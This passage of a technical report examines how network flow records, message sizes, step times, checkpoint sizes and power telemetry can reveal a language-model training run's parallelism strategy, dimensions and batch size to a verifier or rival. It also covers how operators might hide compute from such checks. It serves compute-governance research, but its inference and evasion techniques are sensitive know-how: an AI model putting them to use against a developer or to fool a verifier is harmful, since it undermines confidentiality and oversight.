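| 16,384 | 8 | 16 | 16 | 8 | 2,048 |

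Context parallelism, which Meta used to train on very long texts, divides each text among several chips. The cables were equally compatible with all three configurations, although the last used 16 times as many chips per copy of the model as the others.

Arithmetic can narrow the possible ways a model was split, but it can't identify the one used. Suppose a rival knows that a job used 16,384 chips in servers of eight, and assumes that the developer combined only tensor, pipeline and data parallelism, always in powers of two. If each tensor group has one to eight chips and there are at most 64 pipeline stages, there are 4 × 7 = 28 possible combinations, and an experienced engineer would dismiss many of them at once.

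The limits are also fairly soft, because a badly placed job still runs, only more slowly. When Alibaba moved the training of one of its own models, on more than 2,300 chips, from an older network to HPN, the job went from 19 network blocks to three and training became about 15% faster. Some developers would give up a 15% speedup for an arrangement that suited the wiring less well but made their software easier to run.

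A rival can learn more by combining the wiring plan with a scheduler log that lists the exact machines for each job. *Efficient Pre-Training of LLMs via Topology-Aware Communication Alignment* presents Arnold, a scheduler that matches a job's communication groups to the layout of the data centre. In a cluster with such a scheduler, the positions of a job's chips suggest how they are grouped. For example, if a job has 128 chips in each of several blocks, each block may well hold one copy of the model.

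Optical switches could make a cluster's wiring more revealing. *Beyond Traffic Matrix* (2026) proposes a way to set these switches to fit a training job's communication pattern. The wiring would then change with the job, and a record of the switch settings would reveal a good deal about the parallelism strategy.

### How flow records expose the strategy

Most clusters have fixed cables, so their traffic is better evidence than their wiring. Ordinary cloud computing produces millions of small flows that together seldom use more than 20% of a network card's capacity. Zhai and colleagues report that a chip in a training run has only a few dozen connections, which alternate between almost no traffic and bursts of up to 400 gigabits a second. *Routing for Large ML Models* (Cohen, Yallouz and colleagues, 2025) adds that the same pairs of machines keep exchanging similar amounts of data. According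 to *Beyond Traffic Matrix*, the model's architecture and the parallelism strategy together "strictly" determine which chips communicate, how much they send and what has to happen first. If so, an observer may be able to infer the strategy from the traffic.

*LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) showed that this is possible on a commercial scale. The team, from the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Huawei's cloud business, wanted to find out why customers' training jobs sometimes slowed down. Its engineers knew which machines each customer rented, but not how many jobs the customer ran on them or how it configured them, because customers kept those details from the platform for privacy.

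But the platform had flow records. Its switches copied traffic to a separate server, which recorded each flow's start time, source, destination, size, duration and the switches it passed through. LLMPrism, the resulting system, uses only these records and a map of which chips are in which server. It needs no access to the customers' software and does not look at the content of the messages.

For example, a job might run on four servers, A to D, with eight chips each. Every server uses eight-way tensor parallelism internally. A and B hold the first and second halves of one copy of the model, and C and D hold the two halves of another.

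1. LLMPrism collects about a minute of flows and groups chips that communicate, directly or through others. Chip 1 in server A exchanges data with chip 1 in B and chip 1 in C, and D's chip 1 is connected to both of those. These four chips form a group. So do the four chips numbered 2, and so on, for eight groups in all.
2. Nothing in the flow records links the eight groups, since the tensor-parallel traffic between them never leaves the servers. LLMPrism therefore consults the map and merges groups that occupy exactly the same set of servers. The eight groups become one job with 32 chips.
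3. For every pair of communicating chips, it looks at the gaps between successive flows. Gaps within a training step are much shorter than gaps between steps. A statistical method called Bayesian change-point detection calculates how likely it is that the pattern has just changed, and marks a step boundary when the probability exceeds 95%.
4. It then counts how many different flow sizes each pair uses within a step. Pipeline neighbours pass along the results for one small slice of the batch after another, and every slice produces the same amount of data. Data-parallel partners exchange far more, which the software breaks up into flows of various sizes. If a pair usually has just one flow size per step, LLMPrism labels it as pipeline, and otherwise as data. In the example, A–B and C–D are pipeline pairs, while A–C and B–D are data pairs.
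5. Some data-parallel pairs happen to look like pipeline pairs, so the system checks its labels for consistency. If chip X shares gradients with Y, and Y with Z, then X and Z must belong to the same data-parallel group, and LLMPrism corrects any label that contradicts this.
6. Finally, it rebuilds a timeline for each chip. Every step ends with an exchange of gradients, so the end of that burst marks the end of the step. The gaps between messages are roughly the periods in which the chip was calculating.

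Jiang and colleagues report 100% accuracy in identifying jobs and strategies from one minute of flows, and an error below 0.3% in the timelines. These figures are based on three rather small tests. In a cluster of 2,880 chips, LLMPrism found 19 training jobs, which the researchers confirmed by hand with the teams that ran them. To test how well it identified strategies, they took five jobs with 1,024 chips each and measured the share of chip pairs it labeled correctly. With one minute of data, that share was 96% without the consistency check and 100% with it. They measured the timeline error on a single job, also on 1,024 chips, by comparing the timelines with logs and detailed software measurements.

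All five jobs belonged to internal users, because the researchers could not see outside customers' configurations. The privacy rule hiding those configurations prevented a larger test, though LLMPrism had made that rule much less effective. Five jobs is a small sample, and other companies' software might behave differently. Still, Huawei did not stage the tests in a laboratory, and the system had been running on the live platform since October 2024.

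Once the pairs of communicating chips are labelled, an observer can work out how the model is split by counting. The size of a data-parallel group gives the number of copies of the model, and the length of a pipeline chain gives the number of stages. An observer of Llama 3's main configuration would have counted 128 copies and 16 stages. Dividing 16,384 chips by 128 × 16 gives eight, the degree of tensor parallelism, which could not be observed from the switches.

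The number of flows may provide a second estimate of the number of copies. In the simplest ring method, N copies need 2N − 2 rounds to combine their gradients. Cohen and colleagues calculate that for BLOOM, which BigScience trained with eight copies of the model, every server would send 14 large flows in each exchange, so an observer who counted 14 could infer eight copies. This works only if the software uses the simple ring, and much of it does not. For example, Meta's communication library for Llama 3 created 16 flows between two chips where other libraries would have created one.

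An inspected party should therefore assume that a verifier with one minute of complete flow records can probably reconstruct the parallelism strategy of an ordinary training run. Withholding the wiring plan would not help much, because the only layout information LLMPrism needs is which chips share a server, and a chip inventory would normally include that. LLMPrism uses flow sizes only to sort pairs into two kinds, but the sizes may also be clues to the model's dimensions.

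### The same inference from a cruder record

Flow records list how much data each sender sent to each receiver. An inspected party might reasonably refuse to hand them over, but it might be more willing to share the total traffic of each network card. *SkeletonHunter* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) shows that such totals can be enough to infer which chips in a job actually communicate with each other. The system looks for network faults in Alibaba's cloud, which has more than 40,000 chips. It needs this information to test connections efficiently, but the communication pattern depends on a parallelism strategy that customers do not disclose.

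SkeletonHunter measures the throughput of every card once a second. Training produces rhythmic bursts, and chips that do the same work in different copies of the model have nearly the same rhythm. The system converts each card's measurements into a spectrum, which shows how strong each frequency is over time, and groups cards with similar spectra. It also uses the number of chips the customer requested to rule out unlikely groupings. The groups should be about equally large, their size must divide the total evenly, and no group may contain two cards from the same server.

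In a job with 512 chips and eight-way tensor, pipeline and data parallelism, SkeletonHunter should find 64 groups of eight chips. The group size is the number of copies of the model, so each copy occupies 512 / 8 = 64 chips. Later pipeline stages have their traffic bursts slightly after earlier ones, and these delays separate the eight stages. Each stage therefore has 64 / 8 = 8 chips, which implies eight-way tensor parallelism.

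LLMPrism reads the connections directly and uses timing to interpret them, while SkeletonHunter infers the connections from timing alone. SkeletonHunter's result is therefore more worrying for an inspected party, but less certain. The paper's 98.2% precision and 99.3% recall are for detecting network faults, and Liu and colleagues do not report how often the inferred strategy was right. SkeletonHunter tests only the connections it infers are in use, which reduced the tests in each round from about 60,000 to 2,600 for jobs with 2,048 network cards. Its fault detection results are therefore some indirect evidence, because it would have missed many faults if the inferred pattern had often been badly wrong. But when it cannot group the cards properly, it may test more connections than necessary, so it could still detect faults well if a fair number of its inferences failed.

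Neither team seems to regard its method as an attack. Liu and colleagues call the throughput data "easy-to-obtained", state that their work raises no ethical issues, and warn that examining every packet could cause privacy problems in a shared cloud. LLMPrism and SkeletonHunter suggest that a cloud provider can work out a good deal more about a workload than customers tell it, without changing their software. *Seeing is believing* (2025) still states that operators "have no visibility of the workload", which is a fair account of what customers disclose. The paper discusses a system called Pulse, which infers the type of parallelism from traffic but requires changes to the customer's communication software.

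Measurements have to be frequent enough to capture the rhythm of training steps. A step on Alibaba's cloud typically takes about 30 seconds, so one reading per second works well, but one per minute does not. *SAKURAONE* (2026), a study of a cluster that a single organisation uses to develop language models, used one reading per minute and notes that this smooths out the bursts within a step. Its switch counters also added up all the traffic in a pod, which would make it harder to spy on a single job. For one of the jobs in the study, a smaller job on six servers in the same pod inflated the totals.

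### Where the inference gets harder

An observer who can't see traffic inside a server loses little when servers have eight chips, because the division above recovers the missing factor. The observer would lose more in a system like CloudMatrix384, whose fast domain could hold three 128-chip copies of Llama 3. If monitoring covered only the ordinary network outside that domain, an observer could count the copies and calculate that each had 128 chips, but would not see how the developer had divided those chips between tensor and pipeline parallelism. Larger fast domains therefore remove some of the evidence that LLMPrism relies on, unless the verifier can also monitor the switches inside them.

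Developers try to overlap communication with computation so that chips need not wait for data. Gradients for the last layers can start travelling while the chips are still working on the earlier ones, which spreads the traffic over more of the step and shortens the quiet periods between bursts. Ordinary overlap does not appear to defeat LLMPrism. Its labels were still correct when some of its test jobs used DeepSpeed-ZeRO, a widely used package of techniques that divides the optimiser's data among chips and allows this kind of overlap. More aggressive scheduling might blur the step boundaries, but developers use it for speed rather than secrecy, so nobody has tuned it to confuse an observer.

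Expert parallelism is a more serious complication, because LLMPrism has only two labels, data and pipeline. In a mixture-of-experts model, how much data one chip sends another depends on how many tokens the model routes to the second chip's experts, which changes constantly. The flow-size rule would probably label such a pair data-parallel. The consistency check could then join separate groups into one, and the observer would overestimate the number of copies. Jiang and colleagues mention no mixture-of-experts model among their test jobs. The only model family they name is Llama, and most Llama models have no experts.

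Building a better classifier would probably be fairly easy. Tokens go to their experts and back at many layers in every step, whereas chips exchange gradients mainly at the end, so timing should help separate the two kinds of traffic. Liu and colleagues show the traffic pattern of a mixture-of-experts job on 512 chips. It looks different from an ordinary model's pattern but is still sparse and regular. They say their method can handle it but give no test results. If they are right, expert parallelism would make the strategy harder to identify but would also reveal that the model has experts.

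Asynchronous reinforcement learning violates these systems' assumptions most. LLMPrism assumes that a job keeps one strategy and repeats the same step at regular intervals. Reinforcement learning divides the chips between training the model and generating attempts at tasks. In the asynchronous version, the generating chips keep working with slightly outdated parameters and occasionally receive new ones. Attempts differ in length, so the traffic they produce is irregular. If no parameters are transferred during the minute that LLMPrism examines, its first stage would split the job into several apparently unrelated ones.

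An observer could get around this last problem by collecting data for longer. Sooner or later the training chips have to send out their new parameters, and that transfer would connect the two parts of the job. It would also show how often the developer updates the model that generates the attempts, a step that ordinary pretraining doesn't have. Neither paper reports a test on such a job, so it is not known how much of the strategy an observer could recover from the traffic of a laboratory that now spends most of its compute on reinforcement learning, as Reflection did with Beam.

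## Can message sizes and step times give away a model's dimensions?

LLMPrism uses message sizes only to classify traffic, but engineers can calculate those sizes from the model's dimensions. Avesani and colleagues give the formulas so that network designers can predict the traffic of a planned run. A rival with flow records could try to work backwards from the message sizes to estimate the model's dimensions.

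Four such relations can be derived from standard training practice, for pipeline messages, gradient exchanges, step times and checkpoints. No published attack appears to have used them to measure a large language model from outside. The nearest demonstrations come from federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model and exchange updates. *FLARE* (2025) used the metadata of encrypted Wi-Fi traffic to distinguish broad types of neural network, but did not measure their dimensions. *FLINT* (2026) worked with 5G signals and found that coarse communication statistics could not distinguish modern model families.

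### Pipeline messages and the model's width

Inside a transformer, each token is a list of numbers, and the length of that list is the model's hidden width. A pipeline stage passes on one such list for every token in the micro-batch, the slice of the batch that moves through the pipeline at one time. So

message size = sequences in the micro-batch × tokens per sequence × width × bytes per value

The largest Llama 3 model has a width of 16,384. With one sequence of 8,192 tokens per micro-batch and two bytes per value, the message is

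1 × 8,192 × 16,384 × 2 ≈ 268 million bytes

If the eight chips that share a stage split a 268-megabyte message equally, each sends 33.5 megabytes. This takes about 0.7 milliseconds at 400 gigabits a second, so traffic totals read once a second would combine many messages. An observer would need flow records that include sizes.

Suppose an observer adds up the eight flows and guesses that each value takes two bytes. The result is about 134 million values, which is the number of tokens multiplied by the width. Several pairs fit:

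| Tokens in the micro-batch | Width |
|---|---|
| 4,096 | 32,768 |
| 8,192 | 16,384 |
| 16,384 | 8,192 |
| 32,768 | 4,096 |

Conventions greatly shorten the list of candidates. Developers tend to choose powers of two for sequence lengths and often for widths. The three Llama 3 models, for example, have widths of 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. A rival who knew from the scheduler log that the job used 16,384 chips could probably rule out the narrowest candidate. Conventions also make up for poor measurement. Jiang and colleagues mention lost packets, retransmissions and incomplete records, but an error of several per cent doesn't matter when neighbouring candidates differ by a factor of two.

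A width that is not a power of two can be easier to recognise. For example, 7,168 is 7 × 1,024. Batch sizes and sequence lengths seldom contain a factor of seven, so one in the message size would probably come from the width, and the plausible widths would then be 3,584, 7,168 and 14,336. Some widths fit no neat pattern, such as the 25,872 of a trillion-parameter model in a storage benchmark described by OpenSFS (2026), a file-system association. An observer who considered only powers of two would miss it.

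Sequence length is harder to determine because the message size depends on how many tokens each chip handles. When Meta divided texts of 131,072 tokens among 16 chips, each chip still had 8,192 tokens, so its pipeline message would have stayed at 33.5 megabytes.

The observer would have noticed new traffic, though, because those 16 chips have to exchange keys and values, the data that attention uses to look up other tokens. The size of this exchange could reveal which variant of attention the model uses. To save memory, Llama 3 has only eight sets of keys and values for its 128 attention heads, so each chip's contribution in one layer would be an eighth the size of its pipeline message. If every head had its own set, the contribution would be twice the size of the pipeline message.

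The number of pipeline messages is a clue to the number of layers. *Scaling Llama 3 Training with Efficient Parallelism Strategies* (Chu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) explains that Meta gave each chip several separate pieces of the model, normally one layer each. Eight pieces at each of 16 stages made 128 in total, and a micro-batch crosses from chip to chip after each piece except the last.

The model has 126 layers because Meta removed one from each end to balance memory and computation. An observer who worked out the number of pieces would naturally guess 128. The observer would also have to separate the number of pieces from the number of micro-batches. A typical chip in this arrangement sends 8 × 16 = 128 messages forward per step, but other pairs of numbers, such as 4 × 32, give the same total.

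### Gradient traffic and the parameter count

Since every parameter has one gradient, the amount of gradient data on a chip depends on how many parameters the chip holds:

gradient data per chip = parameters on the chip × bytes per value

An observer who has worked out the parallelism strategy from the traffic pattern knows how many chips hold one copy of the model. Multiplying the number of parameters per chip by that number gives the total parameter count. Llama 3's main configuration used 128 chips per copy, so each chip held about 3.2 billion parameters. In a two-byte format, the gradients for those parameters take up 6.3 gigabytes.

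The network carries more than that, because the chips pass partial sums around before they have the final result. Avesani and colleagues calculate that each chip in a ring of p chips sends

2 × (p − 1) / p × its gradient data

In a ring of eight chips, each chip sends 1.75 times the size of its gradients. If each chip instead sent its gradients directly to the seven others, it would send 7 times their size. Flow records would distinguish the two methods, since a chip in a ring sends only to its neighbour. For Llama 3's 128 copies, the ring multiplier is 1.98, so each chip sends 12.5 gigabytes per step.

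Two assumptions in this calculation did not hold for Meta's actual exchange. First, Meta used a sharded optimiser, in which each data-parallel partner updates only its own share of the parameters. Each partner receives the gradients for its share from the others and later sends them the updated parameters. Second, the calculation assumed a different number of bytes per value. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta sent gradients in a four-byte format to keep training stable.

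If the parameters were sent as two-byte values, each chip sent about 18.8 gigabytes per step. An observer who assumed the plain two-byte exchange would calculate 607 billion parameters, 50% more than the model has.

A careful observer might notice the mistake. Chu and colleagues say that the parameters can travel during the forward pass and the gradients during the backward pass, so the observer could look for a gradient exchange twice as large as the parameter exchange. Four-byte gradients and two-byte parameters would explain that ratio, but so would two-byte gradients and one-byte parameters, which would imply 810 billion parameters. The observer would need other evidence to choose between these explanations.

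More thorough sharding causes larger errors. Some systems do not keep a stage's full parameters on each chip and fetch them again for each pass, so an observer who counted every transfer as new parameters would overestimate the model's size several times over. Meta rejected this kind of sharding for Llama 3's pipeline, partly because of the extra traffic. Gradient compression lowers the estimate, and halving the bytes per gradient halves it.

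### Step time and the batch

The rule C ≈ 6ND also works for a single step, with the tokens in one batch in place of all the training tokens:

parameters × tokens per batch = chips × operations per second per chip × step time / 6

Llama 3's main configuration trained on 2,048 sequences at a time, or 16.8 million tokens. Its 16,384 chips each performed 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so a step should have taken about 6.2 seconds. An observer who measured that time would get

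16,384 × 4 × 10^14 × 6.2 / 6 ≈ 6.8 × 10^18

This again gives only a product, here the parameter count times the batch size. A batch of 8.4 million tokens would imply 810 billion parameters, 16.8 million would imply 405 billion, and 33.6 million would imply 203 billion. Batch sizes are often powers of two, so a rough idea of the model's size from another record might be enough to choose between these options.

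Timing is unlikely to be the main source of error, given how accurate LLMPrism's timeline was. Errors in estimating utilisation matter much more. An observer who guessed 45% when it was 40% would overestimate the product by an eighth. Even a correct average would be slightly off at some hours, since Meta saw throughput vary by 1–2% over the day as midday heat slowed its chips.

The factor of six is fairly safe for Llama 3's ordinary pretraining, because Meta avoided recomputing intermediate results at 8,192 tokens per sequence. It fails for the long texts, because attention's arithmetic grows with the square of the text's length. At 131,072 tokens, attention would add roughly two thirds to the total if every text filled that length.

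Changes in step time may be more revealing than any single measurement. Meta began with batches of 4 million tokens, then doubled both the batch size and the sequence length after 252 million tokens of training. After 2.87 trillion tokens, it doubled the batch size again but kept the sequence length the same. If the chips and parallelism strategy also stayed the same, an observer of this second change would see twice as many messages per step, with message sizes unchanged, and steps about twice as long. A doubled batch is the simplest explanation for that pattern, so the observer could infer the batch-size schedule from traffic even if the absolute batch size remained uncertain.

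### Checkpoints

Checkpoints offer the simplest relation, because their size involves neither the batch nor the number of chips:

parameters = checkpoint size / bytes per parameter

A full Llama 3 checkpoint would take up 5.7 terabytes at 14 bytes per parameter, the common figure for an optimiser with two running averages. Meta's storage system could write that in about three seconds at its sustained rate of 2 terabytes a second. Someone watching the storage network could measure the checkpoint's size by adding up the traffic, without opening a file.

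MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, lists checkpoint sizes for models with the dimensions of Llama 3. Dividing by 14 gives fairly good estimates, but the result depends on whether the sizes are in decimal units or binary ones, which are 7% larger for gigabytes and 10% larger for terabytes:

| Model | Listed checkpoint | Estimate, decimal units | Estimate, binary units |
|---|---|---|---|
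| 8 billion | 105 GB | 7.5 billion | 8.1 billion |
| 70 billion | 912 GB | 65 billion | 70 billion |
| 405 billion | 5.29 TB | 378 billion | 415 billion |

This benchmark tests storage hardware, so it shows what engineers expect a checkpoint to contain more than what any developer saves. Expectations also differ, since MLCommons lists 15 terabytes for the benchmark's trillion-parameter model and OpenSFS lists 18. Glenn Lockwood's web page *storage for LLM training* suggests 16 bytes per parameter, which would mean that a 5.7-terabyte checkpoint came from a model with 354 billion parameters. An optimiser that keeps one running average instead of two would need only 10 bytes per parameter, and an observer who assumed 14 would underestimate the model's parameter count by 29%.

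The storage industry association SNIA (2026) adds that checkpoint size grows with numerical precision and depends on the parallelism strategy. The observer also needs the total size of all the files, because Meta's chips each saved between 1 megabyte and 4 gigabytes. Anyone who saw one 4-gigabyte file and multiplied it by 16,384 chips would wrongly conclude that Llama 3 had 4.7 trillion parameters.

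### Messages between experts

Mixture-of-experts models produce a message that can reveal the width almost directly. Hamidouche, Bachan and colleagues (2025), in *GPU-Initiated Networking for NCCL*, tested software that sends tokens to their experts and brings the results back. Their test used a width of 7,168 and two bytes per value, so one token takes up

7,168 × 2 = 14,336 bytes

Each message to the experts was 14,352 bytes long, including 16 bytes showing where the token came from. Each message coming back was exactly 14,336 bytes. Each message contains one token, so the observer doesn't have to separate the width from a batch size or sequence length. Only the number of bytes per value remains uncertain.

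Hamidouche and colleagues obtained these figures with software for inference, in which a finished model generates text for users. The training version handles thousands of tokens at a time, so its messages need not correspond to single tokens. Even so, a verifier with message-level records from a site that only serves users might learn the width of a model that the developer trained elsewhere, which is awkward for the inspected party. Ordinary flow records might not reveal the width if they combine many messages into one flow.

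Low-precision formats complicate the division. *One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes serving DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with 5,120 bytes per token sent to the experts, at one byte per value. The values sent back take two bytes each. An observer who assumed two bytes per outgoing value would calculate a width of 2,560 instead of 5,120. Comparing the two directions would show that the formats differ, which should make the observer suspect a one-byte format.

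The number of copies sent of each token could reveal how many experts the token uses. Some software sends one copy per chosen expert, so an observer could count them. Li and colleagues' system sends only one copy to each chip, even if that chip holds several of the chosen experts. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses six experts per token. If each were equally likely to be on any of eight chips, the six would be on about 4.4 different chips on average, so an observer could estimate the number of experts but not count them directly. This traffic also stays on the fast links between neighbouring chips, so taps on the ordinary network would miss it.

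For these models, a checkpoint points to the total parameter count, while a step time reflects only the active parameters.

### Splitting, padding and overlap

Observers can usually undo message splitting if they know about it. If Meta's communication library divided a 33.5-megabyte message evenly among its 16 flows, each flow would carry 2.1 megabytes, and an observer who mistook one flow for the whole message would calculate a width of 1,024 instead of 16,384. Adding up simultaneous flows between the same chips would correct this. The observer also has to know how the software sends results from the eight chips that share a pipeline stage, because in some systems each chip sends an eighth of the result and in others each sends a full copy.

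Padding is harder to recognise but probably misleads an observer less. Software sometimes adds empty space to data so that it fits the blocks a chip processes. Padding added about 6% to one memory buffer that Li and colleagues describe. A similar excess in a message would rarely lead an observer to the wrong power of two, but it could easily hide a width such as 7,168, because the total would no longer be divisible by seven.

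Overlap can make it unclear what the bytes are for, although it does not change their number. In Llama 3's main configuration, each chip would send about 8.6 gigabytes of pipeline messages in a step, on top of the 18.8 gigabytes of gradients and parameters. An observer who had only each network card's total of 27.4 gigabytes might attribute all of it to a plain two-byte gradient exchange and calculate about 880 billion parameters. Flow records largely remove this difficulty, because a chip's pipeline neighbours and its data-parallel partners are different chips. An inspected party would therefore reveal considerably more by handing over flow records than by handing over totals.

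### What stays hidden

Message sizes and step times reveal no more about the learning rate than a scheduler log does, because changing the rate affects neither. They would not show, for example, that Meta raised Llama 3's learning rate to a peak of 8 × 10^-5 over the first 8,000 steps and then lowered it along a curve planned for 1.2 million steps.

The data mixture is hidden for a similar reason. A token of computer code takes up as many bytes as a token of French, so an observer could count the tokens without learning what they contained. About half of Llama 3's training tokens were general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in languages other than English. Meta also changed the mixture during training, for example by adding more mathematics and more recent web pages.

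Document lengths might have a faint effect on step times. Llama 3 masks attention between separate documents in the same sequence, so a sequence of many short documents needs less arithmetic than one long document. But the chips wait for one another at every step. Chu and colleagues note that the slowest chip often has a full-length document, and this would conceal most of the variation among the others.

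Numerical formats and optimiser type are less well protected, particularly for open models. A rival who knows the parameter count can use the relations to find the bytes per value. For Llama 3, the size of the gradient exchange would have shown that Meta used four bytes per gradient value, where two are common, and a 5.7-terabyte checkpoint would have suggested an optimiser with two running averages.

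## What do power traces and chip telemetry reveal about a training run?

Power measurements, like network records, can be used to time a training step. A chip draws much more power when it calculates than when it waits for data, and in a large training run thousands of chips calculate and wait almost in unison. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper that proposes a new power supply for AI racks, estimates that a job on 50,000 chips might draw 35 megawatts while computing and 7 megawatts while communicating. A meter on the building's supply could detect a swing of that size without any connection to the chips or their software.

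### The rhythm of a training run

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PowerTrace*, recorded the power of individual chips ten times a second during fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset. Their traces show most of the stages of a run:

1. During startup, power settles at one steady level while the processes start and at another while the software initialises.
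2. The forward pass produces a short stretch of high power.
3. The backward pass lasts longer, since it takes about twice as much arithmetic, and its power varies more.
4. On a large cluster, power then falls while the chips combine their gradients. The optimiser's update is quiet too, probably because the speed of the memory limits it.
5. When the software saves a checkpoint, calculation largely stops and power drops close to the level of a chip that is ready but not working.

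Stages 2 to 4 repeat at every training step. If a developer pauses training to evaluate the model, the chips run forward passes without backward passes or updates, which should produce a different pattern in the power traces and telemetry.

*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites measurements of large jobs on H100 servers, where power swings repeated at intervals from one second to a few tens of seconds. Llama 3's estimated step time of 6.2 seconds is within that range. The American utility Dominion found an oscillation that repeated about every 2.5 seconds (0.40 Hz) in a year of grid measurements. According to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026), a review of research on data centres' electricity use, observers first mistook this oscillation for a grid stability problem.

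If each cycle in the power trace is one training step, the trace shows how long a step takes. Combined with the number of chips, that time gives an estimate of the product of parameters and batch size, just as a step time from network traffic does. Power also fluctuates faster within a step. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) describes fluctuations of 5 to 30 times a second during the computing phase. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) attributes fast oscillations partly to slow chips that hold up the others and to pipeline gaps that leave chips idle.

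The size of the swing might reveal how many chips a job uses, but sources disagree about how far power falls. *EasyRider* gives a fall of 80% for an H100. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) models a fall of about 30%. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) describes the communication phase as a brief spike in power. Some of the disagreement probably arises because software varies in how much it overlaps communication with calculation. If each chip draws 700 watts at full load, an observer who sees a swing of 28 megawatts could be looking at 50,000 chips whose power falls by 80% or 133,000 whose power falls by 30%.

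### Three places to measure

The amount of this pattern a verifier sees depends on where it measures. A facility meter measures the combined power of every chip, fan and pump behind it. A chip can change its power within microseconds, but *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* explains that the chip's power supply holds its input current for one or two mains cycles. The building's total therefore takes roughly 50 milliseconds to respond. The meter can still pick up training steps and checkpoints, but it misses much of the detail within a forward pass.

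The building's own equipment also adds patterns to a power trace. Dominion recorded an oscillation of nearly 15 cycles a second that lasted about two hours, and the facility's owner traced it to backup power units. Other equipment may smooth out the patterns that a meter would otherwise record. Engineers designed EasyRider to protect the grid from sudden power swings, and a meter outside a rack that used it would record only gradual changes in load.

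Outsiders may already have facility-level data, because grid operators routinely measure the power at each substation. Chaudhary and colleagues tested whether such measurements, taken once a second, could show that several data centres were working on the same training job. Their method calculates how much of the variation at all the sites a single shared pattern can explain. For N sites whose power levels vary equally and have the same correlation ρ with one another, that share is

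(1 + (N − 1) × ρ) / N

The share is 0.33 for three unrelated sites and 0.87 if the correlation between them is 0.8. The method also identifies which sites take part in the shared pattern. So far the team has tested it only on a simulated grid with three data centres. If it works on a real grid, a utility could learn that a developer had spread one run over several campuses without either the developer or the verifier disclosing it.

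The second place to measure is the chip itself. Nvidia chips have built-in counters, and *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine of them: power, temperature, two clock speeds, memory in use, how busy the processor and the memory are, and the data sent to and received from the server. Each chip has its own record, so differences between chips remain visible. The operator's software reads the counters, so a verifier can't be sure the values are genuine. But an operator that reports them honestly would still reveal any secrets they contain.

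A verifier could also clamp its own probe around the cable that powers a chip. Gargiulo and Kulp did this with an H200 in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), recording its current ten million times a second. (A side channel is a physical by-product of computation, such as heat or a varying current, that carries information about the computation.) The operator can't alter the readings in software, and they are far more detailed than the counters. However, a probe measures only one quantity on one chip, and somebody has to install and guard it.

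### Which settings shape the trace

LLM-PowerTrace is the best public evidence that a developer's choices affect a power trace. Wang and colleagues recorded 1,788 fine-tuning runs and 405 runs in which a model served requests. For the fine-tuning runs they used four types of Nvidia chip, four chips at a time in a single server, and models with between 0.27 billion and 235 billion parameters. They varied the settings in controlled sweeps and reported where each one mainly showed up:

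| Setting | Main effect on the power trace |
|---|---|
| Model size | Power level and length of a training step |
| Batch size | Power level and length of each pass through a micro-batch |
| Sequence length | Length of the forward and backward passes |
| Gradient accumulation | Number of micro-batches before each update |
| Checkpoint interval | Distance between the dips for saving |
| Parallelism | How power differs between chips, and variation due to communication |
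| Number format | Contrast between the forward and backward passes, and their length |

Gradient accumulation means that a chip processes several micro-batches and sums their gradients before the optimiser updates the model. The number of micro-batches per update and the checkpoint interval look easiest to infer, because an observer would only have to count repetitions and dips in the power trace. In the team's default set-up, the trace of one step has four repetitions of the forward and backward passes, and a dip for a checkpoint follows every fourth step. Parallelism would be harder to see from outside the building, because the main clue is the differences between chips, and a facility meter measures only their combined power.

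Model size, batch size and sequence length are difficult to separate, because increasing any of them makes a step longer. Increasing them also raises the chip's power draw, but only up to its power limit. Beyond that, extra work almost entirely just lengthens the step. Large training runs probably keep their chips near this limit for much of each step, in which case the power level would depend more on the type of chip than on the model.

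Measuring energy does not get around this. Wang and colleagues found that the energy per token roughly follows

energy per token ≈ c₁ × N + c₂ × S + c₃ / (A × B × S)

where N is the number of active parameters, S the sequence length, A the number of micro-batches per update and B the number of sequences in each. The first term reflects the arithmetic that each parameter requires, and the second reflects attention, which costs more per token in longer texts. The third is a fixed cost per step, spread over all the tokens in that step. Researchers who know the settings can predict the energy well. When the team left out one batch size, sequence length or model size at a time and predicted it from the others, the predictions came close to the measurements.

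An observer with a meter could measure the energy of a whole step but not the number of tokens in it, and so would again learn little more than the product of parameters and batch size. The constants also depend on the chip and the fine-tuning method, so the observer would first need to measure them on similar equipment.

LLM-PowerTrace shows how settings affect power, but it does not test whether anyone could recover the settings from the power. That may not be possible even when the settings predict power well. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, explain why even the total amount of computation is hard to infer. The energy of an operation depends on the number format, the chip's voltage, where the data sits in memory and even the values being multiplied, so different workloads can produce identical power traces.

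Kimpson and colleagues calculated the most hidden computing that a power trace could not rule out if the operator was trying to deceive the verifier. On A100 chips, the worst case was 1.16 times the machine's full capacity in the declared number format. If the verifier had extra information and could rerun the declared work, this fell to 0.059 times the machine's capacity. An honest developer's power trace would reveal more than these figures suggest, because the developer has no reason to choose unusual settings. A rival could assume a common number format and a normal voltage and would often be right.

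LLM-PowerTrace's default runs all used the same learning rate, optimiser and text, among other settings, so the dataset can't show whether these affect power. It also contains no multi-server runs or whole-facility measurements, which the team plans to add. A pretraining run on thousands of chips would have long exchanges of gradients that four chips in one server can't reproduce.

The serving runs suggest that power traces could also reveal how many people use a model. When a server handles a request, it first reads the prompt in a short burst of high power, then generates the answer at lower power. Wang and colleagues built a formula that estimates a server's average power from the type of chip, the model's size, the number of requests in progress and the length of the texts. Its median error was 2.7%. The pattern in which requests arrived affected the shape of the trace more than anything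 else. A rival who already knew the model and the hardware might be able to use the formula in reverse to estimate demand, but this is also untested.

### Telling training from other work

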